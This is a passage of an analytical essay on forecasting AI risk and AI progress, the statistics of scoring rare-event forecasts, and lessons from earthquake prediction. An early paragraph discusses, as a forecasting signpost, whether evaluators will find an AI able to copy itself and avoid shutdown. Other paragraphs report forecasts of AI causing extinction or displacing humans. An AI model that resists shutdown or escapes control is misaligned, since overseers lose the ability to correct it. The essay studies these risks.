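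The two sides spent eight weeks reading, arguing and holding video calls. The worried group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many who changed their forecasts did not attribute the change to the arguments. Lack of effort probably does not explain the continued disagreement, because the median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31, and each group could summarise the other's case well.

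They also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and might narrow the disagreement. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could do things such as copy itself and avoid being shut down. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments for the danger but said that a real demonstration would make them more concerned. The worried group would be somewhat reassured if years of progress produced no such finding. The Institute expected the answer to narrow the 22.7-percentage-point gap between the groups by only 1.2 points.

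Evidence that moves the sceptics tends to look unimportant when the change is measured in percentage points. If a finding raised their estimate tenfold, from 0.12% to 1.2%, it would close only about 5% of the distance to 20%. The odds implied by 0.12% and 20% differ by a factor of about 208, and the same tenfold rise covers 43% of that distance on a logarithmic scale. The percentage-point scale suits a government deciding how much to spend on prevention, because expected harm grows in proportion to probability. The logarithmic scale is better for judging how much more evidence the sceptics would need to reach 20%.

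Some popular topics, including the near-term economic effects of AI and progress in many of its abilities, mattered little to either side. But both groups said they would learn a lot from whether their own peers changed their minds. This is an awkward signpost, because if they all wait for their peers, they may never change their minds.

The sides' forecasts on some other questions were closer than the headline figures. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median worried participant 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically important mental work. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that within the next thousand years AI would do severe damage, which included extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. But the sceptics' median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while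 the worried group's was 2045. Much of the dispute is therefore about what happens between the arrival of powerful AI and the end of this century, including whether AI systems would often develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be for them to kill everyone and how well society would respond.

These differences came from different starting points. The sceptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group began from cases in which a more intelligent species drove others to extinction, as humans did to many large mammals. The Institute also found that the worried group gave more weight to arguments with several steps.

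Readers of the Institute's summary disagreed about what that meant. One argued that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that this one's failure to persuade people with good forecasting records counts heavily against it. Another thought that anyone who predicts a break with the past needs a theory, because the historical record favours the other side. A third pointed out that, by the worried group's own summary, survival also depends on a long chain of assumptions, since it "requires many things to go right". Which side needs more assumptions depends on which outcome one treats as the default, and no question in the study tested that.

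### Better questions, but still weak ones

The signposts may have had little value because the questions were poor. In the conditional-trees study, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran between May 2022 and October 2023, researchers tried to write better ones. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters about which events would change their minds, and turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how much the answer to each question would change their view of whether AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100.

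The researchers compared the questions from the interviews with the AI questions that had the most forecasters on two popular platforms. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative (p = 0.025). Among questions resolving between 2050 and 2070, they were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The ninefold difference is between small amounts. Learning the answer to the best platform question would give the superforecasters 0.28% of the information they would get from knowing the final outcome. The best interview question for 2030, at 3.55%, was whether AI systems would do serious damage through administrative power, for example by freezing assets that affect at least 1% of a country's population for over a year, or by keeping at least 5% of adults from voting in a national election. The best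 question overall, at 6.34%, was about large-scale deaths caused by AI followed by an ineffective response.

These figures are averages over eight people. An average of 6.34% could mean that all eight found the question moderately useful, or that one found it very useful and seven found it worthless. The platform questions were also easy to beat, because people choose popular questions that interest them without considering how they bear on extinction. The scores record how much people think they would change their minds, and nobody has yet checked whether they do.

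In the study, as in the collaboration, superforecasters valued questions about concrete harm, while the experts preferred questions about what AI systems can do and whether developers have made them safe.

The Institute suggests that language models might make the method cheaper by writing or filtering questions. They may be less useful for estimating how much each answer should change the estimated risk, which requires forecasting one event on the condition that another happens. Alexander reports that AI forecasters did significantly worse on these conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Institute tested them about a year earlier. In November 2026, people at the Institute still thought AI was behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions.

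### Forecasts of a Millennium Prize Problem

AI systems also forecast AI progress, and in 2026 they made much the same mistake as people. Alexander writes that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem that year. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for the solution to each of these seven mathematical problems.

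AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem first. The problem concerns the equations that describe how fluids flow. On 8 September, OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents had shown that these equations can "blow up", and a computer had checked the proof in the language Lean, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). The Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), djbinder credits that proof to Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, working with the company's internal models.

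If the forecast was 5% and the question simply asked whether AI would solve one of the problems, its Brier score was 0.90, close to the worst possible. But Alexander does not name the forecasters or give the question's wording, so readers can't tell from his account what would have counted as a yes.

Earlier forecasts of when AI will solve a Millennium Problem used very different rules, so the wording of the question matters a great deal. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a December 2024 survey that asked more than 1,000 AI researchers about unsolved problems of this kind. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) requires the AI to work alone and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. Tetlock and Karger (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, asked 339 experts and counted solutions that AI had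 "substantially" assisted. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* adds the forecasts of the panel's superforecasters and those of one of them, Dan Mayland, who also works on the panel's research.

| Forecaster | What counts | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | AI solves an open problem of this kind | median year about 2054 |
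| 17 Metaculus forecasters | AI alone, in a peer-reviewed journal | median date December 2035 |
| Panel experts | AI solves or substantially assists | 20.4% by 2030, 60% by 2040 |
| Panel superforecasters | as above | 20.5% by 2030 |
| Dan Mayland | as above | 2% by 2027, 40% by 2030, 80% by 2040 |

Mayland's 2% forecast reflects the rules for resolving the question and almost nothing about AI. He noticed that the panel would count a problem as solved only when the Clay Institute did, and that the Clay Institute waits at least two years after a solution is published. A Yes by the end of 2027 therefore needed a published proof by the end of 2025. Even someone who knew in 2025 that AI would solve Navier–Stokes in September 2026 should have put the chance of a Yes by the end of 2027 near zero.

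Todd, who sits on the panel, calls his own 7% forecast for December 2027 "woefully off". It was far off as a forecast of what AI would do, but under the Clay rule the panel's 2027 question should resolve No, so 7% will receive an excellent Brier score of 0.005.

The 2030 question has the same weakness. The earliest possible date for a Yes is September 2028. The Clay Institute recognised Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture, the only Millennium Prize problem solved earlier, seven years after he published it. The same delay would put recognition of the Navier–Stokes proof in 2033. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reported that the prizes were still unclaimed in early December 2026 and that OpenAI had said it would not seek one. The panel's result for 2030 will thus depend mainly on how quickly a committee acts.

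Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, made one of the better public predictions, though he had a product to promote. In early 2025 he said that his company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems, and later press reports suggested it was Navier–Stokes. OpenAI's agents solved it about 20 months later. Mayland says he had to decide whether Hassabis's statement was serious or hype, and that it influenced his forecast more than anything else.

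### What one miss should do to trust

When an event that a forecaster called 5% likely happens, it should not destroy trust in the forecaster, since 5% events do happen. How far trust should fall depends on how likely the forecaster was to be miscalibrated, and how badly. Suppose someone is 80% sure that a forecaster is well calibrated on AI progress, and thinks that otherwise the forecaster expects progress to be too slow, so that events they call 5% likely happen 30% of the time. The event is six times as likely if the forecaster is miscalibrated, so the odds of good calibration fall from 4:1 to 4:6, or from 80% to 40%. The next time the forecaster says 5%, this person should read it as about 20%, up from 10% before the event.

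That assumes critics chose this forecast before knowing how it turned out, but they usually pick the misses afterwards. A well-calibrated forecaster who gives 5% to each of 20 independent events has a 64% chance of at least one miss, and a forecaster who underestimates the pace of events is almost certain to have one. Learning only that at least one of the 20 forecasts missed should therefore lower confidence that the forecaster is well calibrated from 80% to 72%, and the forecaster's next 5% forecast should be treated as 12%.

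Alexander chose the example to illustrate a pattern, so the second calculation would fit his case better than the first if this were the only miss, but other forecasts about AI were also too low. Forecasts of AI performance on the MATH test that Steinhardt commissioned in 2021 were much too low (*Has Progress on Math been Surprising?*, 2022). In August 2025, Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI reached 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion of combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies passed that by July.

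In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes a forecast of hers that looked too low within two months. In January she predicted that by the end of the year AI would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a person 24 hours. The best model at the time managed about 5 hours, and its successor soon managed about 12, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 66.

Other forecasts have been too high. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored their own scenario, in which AI reaches superintelligence during 2027. They found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares forecasts of the length of tasks AI can complete with OpenAI's data on its own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the task lengths extrapolated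 from METR's tests were 33 times those in OpenAI's data, and those in the AI 2027 scenario were 111 times those in the data. Todd adds that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment and economic output by now. On this record, the case for raising forecasts is much clearer for test scores and mathematical results than for AI's effect on ordinary work.

None of this helps much in choosing between the two sides on catastrophe. Human and AI forecasters reportedly shared the 5% forecast, and the panel's experts and superforecasters gave almost identical answers for 2030. Because the groups' forecasts differed so little, the result should lower trust in all of them on AI progress without favoring any one group.

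Faster progress alone would not bring the sceptics in the 2023 collaboration from their 0.12% forecast of catastrophe to near 20% either. They already gave powerful AI a 90% chance of arriving by 2100. If a catastrophe requires powerful AI, making AI's arrival certain would raise their forecast only to 0.13%. An earlier arrival would also leave more time for a catastrophe, but if it moved from 2070 to 2030 and the yearly risk stayed the same, the forecast would rise from 0.12% to only 0.28%.

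The misses do more to weaken the sceptics' starting assumption, which was that the world would change slowly. On AI tests, it changed quickly. If the same assumption produced their low estimate of catastrophe, that estimate deserves less trust too. Astral Codex Ten applies the same doubt to AI forecasters, who gave a 1 to 2% chance to a US–China treaty to slow AI, with computer-based checks on compliance. The writer remained hopeful, partly because AI experts had previously predicted AI's course better than superforecasters. That reason is fair, but it also suits the writer, whose movement is working for such a treaty.

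How much less to trust the sceptics depends on how well accuracy on early questions carries over to late ones. Someone who trusted the worried group and the sceptics equally would put the risk at about 10.1%, the average of 20% and 0.12%. If they applied the specialists' 3 to 1 advantage on AI tests in full, the worried group's weight would rise to 75% and the estimate to 15%. If they thought there was only a 10% chance that this advantage carries over to catastrophe, the weight would rise to 52.5% and the estimate to 10.6%. The tournament's near-zero correlations are a reason to stay closer to 10.6%.

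More results will arrive in 2030, when most of the collaboration's questions and the next group of tournament questions resolve. The Institute says it is still unclear how much these results should change anyone's view of 2100. One tournament question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. The specialists gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. A Yes would favour the specialists by 9 to 1, but a No would favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1.

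## Why rare events take so many cases

When both sides consider an event unlikely, as in the Bostrom question, almost all the evidence comes from the few cases in which the event happens.

Suppose one side says that something will happen in 2 of every 1,000 cases and the other says 1 in 1,000. Each time it happens, the odds in favour of the first side double. Each time it doesn't, they fall by only a tenth of one per cent. If the first side is right, the expected evidence per case is

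D(0.002, 0.001) = 0.002 × ln 2 + 0.998 × ln(0.998/0.999) = 0.00039.

Odds of 20 to 1 require a total of 3.0, which takes about 7,700 cases, including about 15 events. Even with that many cases, the correct side has slightly less than a 50% chance of reaching 20 to 1. With 25,000 cases and about 50 events, the chance is 91%.

When both probabilities are small, the number of events needed depends only on the ratio between them. If the higher forecast is k times the lower one, and the higher one is right, the test needs about

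3.0 / (ln k − 1 + 1/k)

events. A dispute between 2 in a million and 1 in a million therefore also takes about 15 events, but it takes 7.7 million cases to produce them. In the table, the lower forecast is always 1 in 1,000.

| Higher forecast | Cases needed if it is right | Events among them | Cases needed if the lower forecast is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 in 1,000 | 27,700 | 41 | 31,600 |
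| 2 in 1,000 | 7,700 | 15 | 9,700 |
| 3 in 1,000 | 2,300 | 7 | 3,300 |
| 10 in 1,000 | 210 | 2 | 440 |
| 100 in 1,000 | 8 | 1 | 30 |

Anyone planning a test of predictions about rare events should estimate how many events it will produce, because even a huge number of cases can provide very little evidence if few events occur. It also helps a great deal to find questions on which the two sides' predicted probabilities differ tenfold rather than twofold.

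Even a tenfold disagreement can take centuries to settle if each case is a year. Suppose one side puts the yearly risk of some disaster at 1 in 100 and the other at 1 in 1,000. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 for the correct figure would take about 210 years on average if the higher one is right and about 440 if the lower one is. A single disaster multiplies the odds in favour of the higher figure by 10, while a year without one lowers them by less than 1%. With no disasters at all, reaching 20 to 1 for the lower figure would take 331 years.

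### How the two scores treat small probabilities

The Brier score barely separates a forecast of 1% from one of 0.1%. If either forecast is exactly right, its expected lead over the other is (0.01 − 0.001)², or 0.000081, the same as between forecasts of 50.9% and 50%. If the event happens, the forecaster who said 1% gains 0.018 on the other. Saying 60% instead of 50% on an ordinary question that resolves Yes gains 0.09. In a tournament with both kinds of question, the rare events will hardly affect the Brier ranking. Under the log score, the gain is 2.3 for saying 1% instead of 0.1% when the rare event happens, and 0.18 for saying 60% instead of 50% on the ordinary question.

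The Brier score can rank a forecaster who calls a real danger impossible above one who overestimates it. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, show that a forecast of zero scores better on average than any forecast more than twice the true probability. If the true chance of an earthquake is 1 in 1,000, a forecaster who says zero will tend to beat one who says 3 in 1,000. The log score gives the forecast of zero an infinite penalty if an earthquake happens. Serafini and colleagues suggest that the log score may suit alarm systems better, because overconfidence there can lead to deaths.

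However, a log score can depend on very few outcomes. In the earlier dispute about yearly risk, suppose one disaster happens in 200 years. Relative to the forecaster who said 0.1%, the one who said 1% gains 2.3 in the disaster year and loses 1.8 over the other 199, so the total slightly favours 1%. Without that disaster, the total would favour 0.1% by 1.8.

If every question has the same pair of probabilities, the choice between the two scores matters less, because both then depend only on the number of events. Serafini and colleagues work through an example with 10,000 map squares. One forecast gives each square a 1 in 1,000 chance of an earthquake, and the other gives a third of that, so the expected numbers of active squares are 10 and 3.3. The researchers ask which forecast is closer to the truth, without assuming that either is right, and declare a winner only if the 95% interval for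 the difference in scores excludes zero.

The higher forecast wins if at least 13 squares are active under the Brier score, or 12 under the log score. The lower forecast wins if at most one is active. Even when the higher forecast is exactly right, the test is inconclusive 79% of the time with the Brier score and 70% with the log score. When the lower forecast is right, it is inconclusive about 85% of the time with either score. A likelihood ratio would pass 20 to 1 after only nine active squares, but only because it compares the two forecasts with each other and does not account for the possibility that both are wrong.

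### The forecaster's dilemma

People usually check forecasts of disaster only after a disaster, when they ask who predicted it. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that this habit rewards people who always predict disaster.

Suppose that each of 1,000 towns has a 1% chance of a flood, and 10 of them flood. An accurate forecaster gave every town 1%, and an alarmist gave every town 90%. On the 10 flooded towns alone, the alarmist has a Brier score of 0.01 and the accurate forecaster has 0.98. On all 1,000 towns, the alarmist scores 0.80 and the accurate forecaster scores 0.01.

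Lerch and colleagues found the same reversal in a simulation with 10,000 outcomes. One forecaster made the best possible use of the available information. An "extremist" had the same information but added 2.5 to every forecast, which is 2.5 times the standard deviation of the outcomes. The extremist's average error was 2.51, compared with 0.64 for the first forecaster. But on the largest 5% of outcomes, the extremist's error was 1.16 and the first forecaster's was 1.35.

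Honest forecasters can look incompetent after a disaster. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the example of a shop that sells out of strawberries by midday. If managers review the sales forecasts only on such days, the forecasts will look too low even if they are well calibrated, because demand on those days was unusually high.

After an earthquake killed 309 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila in 2009, six scientists and a government official stood trial for not warning the public. In 2012 a court sentenced each of them to six years in prison, and Italy's supreme court acquitted the scientists in 2015. According to Serafini and colleagues, the estimated probability of a strong earthquake near L'Aquila in the days before was around 1 in 1,000. If that was right, someone who raised an alarm every time the probability was that high would have been wrong about 999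 times out of 1,000.

The remedy is to choose cases by their forecasts rather than their outcomes. Two sides could agree to score every town that either of them gave more than a 5% chance of flooding, whether or not it flooded. If they are forecasting a quantity, such as the height of a flood, they can also use a weighted score that mainly counts errors about dangerous levels, as long as they apply it to every case. However, Lerch and colleagues argue that the ordinary log score is better for testing which of two forecasters is more accurate.

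### Two decades of registered earthquake forecasts

Seismologists have run prospective tests on rare events since 2006, when the Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models experiment (RELM) began with 17 forecasts of where in California earthquakes of magnitude 4.95 or more would occur over the next five years. The plan specified the source of the earthquake data, how to process it and the proposed tests (Zechar, Schorlemmer and colleagues, 2013, *Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models I*). Each forecast gave expected numbers of earthquakes for up to 7,682 grid squares.

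Only 31 target earthquakes occurred, in 22 of the squares. A magnitude 7.2 earthquake in northern Mexico and its associated shocks made up more than half of the 31, so, like forecasts of the same hurricane, they were not independent. The best forecast came from a fairly simple model that smoothed a map of past earthquakes, including ones as small as magnitude 2.

Other seismologists then tried to improve on the winner by combining it with the losing models, using the weights that best fitted the earthquakes of those five years. Bayona, Savran and colleagues (2022), in *Prospective evaluation of multiplicative hybrid earthquake forecasting models in California*, tested 16 of these hybrids on the 40 target earthquakes of the next ten years. None was significantly better than the original winner.

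One hybrid model added measurements of how the ground was deforming. In the backtest, which covered 22 earthquakes in southern California, its log score was higher than the winner's by at least 0.5 per earthquake, a likelihood ratio of about 60,000 to 1 in its favour. In the live test, which covered 13 earthquakes, its score was lower than the winner's by 0.68 per earthquake, a ratio of about 7,000 to 1 against it. Both ratios overstate the evidence because they treat aftershocks as independent, but the reversal shows how easily a model can fit chance patterns in a small sample.

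Chance also affected the live test. California had 83 target earthquakes in the 1990s, twice as many as in the test decade, and Bayona and colleagues think that fault-based models might do better after large earthquakes on major faults. A few squares also dominated the scores. The 30 squares that had earthquakes accounted for 83% of the winner's total log penalty for locations, and the six with more than one earthquake accounted for 39%. When the researchers counted only whether a square had any earthquake, those six squares' share fell to 18%.

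RELM's successor, the Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP), used smaller earthquakes and daily forecasts. *Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with prospective decadal observations in California* (Bayona, Serafini and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 27 models that ran automatically between 2007 and 2018. The models produced 51,625 forecasts, most of which gave an expected number of earthquakes for each of 391,782 combinations of place and magnitude. The researchers could check these numbers, up to 20 billion in total, against only 597 earthquakes of magnitude 3.95 or more.

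The main analysis covered 21 of the models. Of these, 20 predicted totals consistent with the number of earthquakes observed, and 15 predicted locations consistent with where they occurred. The result for totals is weaker than it sounds, because the researchers made that test easier to pass by widening the allowed range to reflect the way earthquakes cluster. If the test had assumed that earthquakes occur independently, only two models would have passed it.

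The comparison with the RELM winner, whose map never changes, was more demanding. Between January 2009 and September 2010, when 214 earthquakes struck 89 squares, the two best daily models led it by about 5.85 in log score per active square. Between July and October 2012, when 27 earthquakes struck 15 squares, the best model's lead of 0.81 was not statistically significant. All the available models underestimated the number of earthquakes on the days the four main bursts of activity began.

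### Neural networks against the experts' formula

Most of the strong daily models are ETAS (epidemic-type aftershock sequence) models, in which each earthquake temporarily raises the chance of others nearby, much as one infection leads to more. Seismologists wrote the ETAS formula from decades of observations, whereas neural networks have to learn the pattern from the data.

Stockman, Lawson and Werner (2024), in *EarthquakeNPP*, backtested five neural networks on Californian earthquakes, and none beat ETAS. All five had looked promising in earlier work, but nobody had compared them with ETAS. One widely used test had also excluded the period around Japan's magnitude 9.0 earthquake of 2011 as an outlier, although the largest earthquakes are the ones people most need to forecast. The same test alternated training and test periods, so a network could learn from an earthquake's aftershocks before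 being tested on the earthquake itself. Stockman and colleagues mention two other networks that modestly outperformed a version of ETAS that forecasts when earthquakes will happen but not where.

*How to quantify earthquake predictability?* (2026) still treats ETAS-type models as the strongest established benchmark. In *Scaling-law-informed neural point processes for earthquake sequence forecasting* (2026), a purely neural model did not consistently beat ETAS on three Italian earthquake sequences, while a network given information from ETAS did better. All these networks learned only from earthquake records, so the results do not show how a general-purpose AI system would do.

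A single event can make a neural network look better than a simpler model. *Evaluating Neural Probabilistic Forecasts of Sparse Earthquake Counts* (Alim, 2026) compared a network with a simple linear model on weekly earthquake counts in Central Asia. The network's error was 3.4% smaller over 4,420 combinations of place and week, but the whole gain came from one of them. Without it, the network was 0.7% worse. The paper corrects an earlier one by Alim, in which several claims had rested on flaws of this kind.

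A forecast can also be useful when it improves the score only slightly. Srivastava (2026) reports that a deep-learning model had a slightly but consistently better Brier score than a forecast based on each place's past earthquake rate. Suppose the usual chance is 0.1% and a model correctly recognises that it has risen to 1%. The model's Brier score will be only 0.8% better than if it had kept forecasting 0.1%, although knowing about a tenfold rise in danger could be very valuable.

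### Ways to shorten the wait

Testing the same forecasters in many places produces more events. If the yearly risk is independent in each of 100 places, the 210-year wait in the earlier example falls to about two years. Seismologists have done this with a global model that combines past earthquakes with measurements of ground deformation. According to Bayona and colleagues' 2022 paper, its developers fitted it to 1,085 earthquakes, and it kept its lead over both of its components on the next 651. The Californian hybrids, which were fitted to only 31 earthquakes, did not keep their lead.

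Pooling assumes that a forecaster who does well in one place will do well in another, but a model can have a good global average and still fail in California. Pooling also assumes that results in different places are independent. If the results in the 100 places have a correlation of 0.1, the formula for grouped hurricane forecasts counts them as only about nine independent places, and the wait rises to 23 years. Pooling places is impossible when the disaster would affect the whole world at once.

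Less severe events can also provide evidence. CSEP used a lower magnitude threshold than RELM, which gave it about 54 earthquakes a year instead of about six. The breast-screening trial similarly counted interval cancers instead of deaths. Under the well-tested Gutenberg–Richter law, the number of earthquakes falls by a factor of 10ᵇ for each one-unit increase in magnitude, where b is usually close to 1.

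This approach assumes that the smaller events have the same causes as the disasters and that the rule connecting them still holds for the largest events. Small errors in the rule grow as it is extended to larger events. With b = 1, a region has one earthquake of magnitude 7 or more for every 1,000 of magnitude 4 or more. With b = 0.9 it has two, and the small earthquakes alone may not show which value is right. In the CSEP test, one model predicted unusually many earthquakes between magnitudes 6 and 7, but its region had none above 6 during the test, so the test provided little evidence about the range that mattered most.

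People also record small events less reliably. In the Central Asian data, the standard models predicted 0.72 very busy weeks at a given place, but there were six, so the prediction was too low by a factor of 8.3. When Alim added the catalogue's smaller earthquakes, whose records were missing many events, the extra data hid most of the problem, and the prediction appeared to be too low by a factor of only 2.8.

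A third approach is to check the evidence after every outcome and stop as soon as there is enough. With a likelihood ratio, this can produce a false winner, as in the earlier coin-toss example. *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance* (Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) solves this with e-values, which work like a gambler's bankroll. The gambler starts with £1 and, before each outcome, stakes part of the money on one side having the better score. The payouts are set so that if that side is no better, the gambler cannot expect to make money, and the chance that the bankroll ever reaches £20 is at most 1 in 20, however often anyone checks.

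In a simple version, the gambler multiplies the bankroll on each question by 1 plus the chosen side's lead in Brier score. Suppose one side always says 70%, the other always says 30%, and each event has a 50% chance of happening. The multiplier is then 1.4 after a win and 0.6 after a loss. One of each leaves 84% of the bankroll, so it tends to shrink. If the gambler multiplies by the likelihood ratio instead, a win and a loss cancel exactly.

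*Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) presents a similar test of whether a single forecaster is well calibrated. These methods need few assumptions about how the outcomes arise, but whoever runs the test must set each stake before seeing the outcome. In Henzi and Ziegel's study of rain forecasts, e-values led to the same conclusions as conventional tests.

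The protection requires more questions. If 70% is right, the simple version needs about 36 questions on average to reach £20, whereas the likelihood ratio needs about 9 to reach 20 to 1. The increase is much greater for rare events. In the dispute over whether a yearly risk is 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000, the expected wait of 210 years depends on assuming that one of the two figures is right. If the higher figure is right, showing that it is the better forecast without that assumption takes about 900 years with the log score and 2,000 with the Brier score.

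## When the answer comes too late

Many decisions cannot wait even the few years that a medical trial takes, so people have to act before the answer arrives. By then, the AI under test may also be out of use, and the experts or the world may have changed.

By July 2021, German clinics were using AI to help read mammograms. MASAI, the Swedish screening trial, published its first results two years later, so those clinics had to decide without them.

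MASAI tested version 1.7 of the Transpara software. The main result appeared almost five years after the first woman enrolled, and by then the maker was selling version 2. Forecasting models go out of date faster. In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues reported that GPT-4.5 was the best AI model on ForecastBench. The model was eight months old, and OpenAI had already withdrawn it from its service for software developers. By July 2026, newer systems had overtaken it.

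The questions can go out of date too. In 1988 Philip Tetlock asked forecasters which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers over the next 25 years. The Soviet Union broke up three years later, and his 1997 list of candidates included two newly independent countries, Ukraine and Kazakhstan. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) describes both rounds. Human forecasters also change, partly because they now use AI, so their old forecasts are a poor stand-in for current ones. Good Judgment made this complaint about ForecastBench.

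### When a record can pass to a new version

If every update erased an AI system's record, no system would ever have a long one. We don't hold people to that standard. The National Hurricane Center keeps its record when forecasters retire, and doctors keep theirs after a training course. A new version of an AI system usually shares much of the old one's design and data and is better on average.

However, an update can change the few cases that matter most. Suppose a new version of Transpara sorted 99% of MASAI's mammograms the same way as the old one. It would still sort 10 women in every 1,000 differently. Radiologists using the old version found cancer in only 6.4 per 1,000, so the two versions could differ on most of the cancers.

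The maker should therefore run both versions on stored mammograms and compare them on the women who turned out to have cancer. Even this comparison favours the old version, because radiologists found some of those cancers thanks to its marks.

The US Food and Drug Administration lets the maker of an AI medical device describe planned updates in advance, along with the tests they must pass, so the maker doesn't have to apply again for each one. Another solution is to keep the record for a procedure, such as always using a company's newest model with the same instructions. Metaculus's bot team has roughly this kind of record, since bot makers can update their bots at any time. This kind of record suits a user who will also keep updating, as long as the next update resembles the earlier ones.

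A more capable model can forecast better at short range but worse at long range, which is the best reason for caution. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) compared 28 models on Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilisations build cities and fight wars. The models read a report on a game and predicted quantities such as a civilisation's treasury. The rank correlation between a model's general capability and its accuracy was +0.67 for forecasts 30 turns ahead and −0.42 for forecasts 210 turns ahead.

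The same reversal appeared in 1,339 measles seasons in American states between 1928 and 1962, where the correlation was +0.64 two weeks ahead and −0.41 twenty weeks ahead. The more capable models recognised exponential growth and extended it further, so their high-end estimates were further off when the growth stopped. The more capable models did better on artificial data that grew in a straight line before a similar crash. In another test, Claude Opus 4.6 noted that a currency reform might end Brazil's inflation of the late 1980s, then gave a central forecast about seven million times too high.

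These results have limits. The 95% intervals for both negative correlations only just exclude zero, and the models forecasting measles were given numbers without being told what they represented. When Merrill and colleagues named the country and the disease in a similar test on Covid-19, the more capable models went back to doing better, but naming the subject did not help with hyperinflation. The reversal also disappeared on yes-or-no questions about the Freeciv games. A benchmark made up of such questions, like ForecastBench, could therefore score a new version of a model as better even if its long-range estimates are worse.

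### Forecasts that have had decades to resolve

There is little evidence on whether people's forecasting skill lasts over long periods. Tetlock's forecasters gave probabilities for the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, when he also asked whether national borders would change. The table shows average Brier scores for the three periods and how fast the error grew.

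| Subject | Specialists | Others | Rise in Brier score per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of nuclear weapons | 0.034 | 0.057 | 0.002 |
| Changes to borders | 0.097 | 0.092 | 0.005 |

Specialists in nuclear proliferation were clearly more accurate than other forecasters, and not because they predicted proliferation everywhere. When they gave a country more than a 50% chance of declaring itself a nuclear power, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others. Specialists in border disputes were no more accurate than other forecasters. Tetlock and colleagues note that accuracy fell more slowly on the subject where specialists were better from the start. That would be encouraging for anyone hoping to extrapolate from a short record, but it rests on only two subjects.

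The nuclear result is weaker than its p-value of less than 0.001 suggests. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers. The statistical test counted 126 combinations of country, starting year and period as separate cases, although many of them depended on the same three events. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge other faults. They chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a chance, allowed about a minute per country and offered a scale in steps of 10 percentage points, so 65% of all answers were zero.

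The 1997 round also shows that a good record can fail to help. The proliferation specialists gave an 11% chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 25 years, and the others gave 18%. Nobody did, so the specialists scored better. But the two groups gave 40% and 42% for the next 100 years, so it makes almost no difference which group one trusts. The specialists would have scored worse if a nuclear war had broken out in the first ten years.

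For Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Luke Muehlhauser looked for older evidence and found little he could use. Many old forecasts were too vague to judge, such as one from 1964 that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988. Few came with probabilities, and there was usually no simple baseline for judging how difficult they had been.

He commissioned a new study of more than 400 old forecasts, but it treated each one as a prediction of when something would first happen. For example, a 1975 forecast described the antennas that deep-space tracking stations would have in 1985. The study marked it as 13 years off because the stations already had those antennas in 1972.

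Muehlhauser's most useful figures came from the Good Judgment Project, the tournament that identified the first superforecasters. The superforecasters distinguished events that would happen from those that wouldn't about as well 375 days before a question closed as 125 days before. Ordinary forecasters did no better than chance at 375 days. This suggests that selected people can be as skilled at forecasting a year ahead as a few months ahead. But a year is far shorter than the horizon of forecasts about 2100. Also, only questions that stayed open for over a year could contribute to the 375-day figure, so the two figures may come from different kinds of question.

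### Surrogate outcomes and signposts

Medical researchers often measure an early outcome, called a surrogate, in place of a later one that it usually goes with. For example, they may measure blood pressure instead of strokes. If an AI and a panel of doctors disagree about which treatment will save more lives, their predictions could be scored on a surrogate within months.

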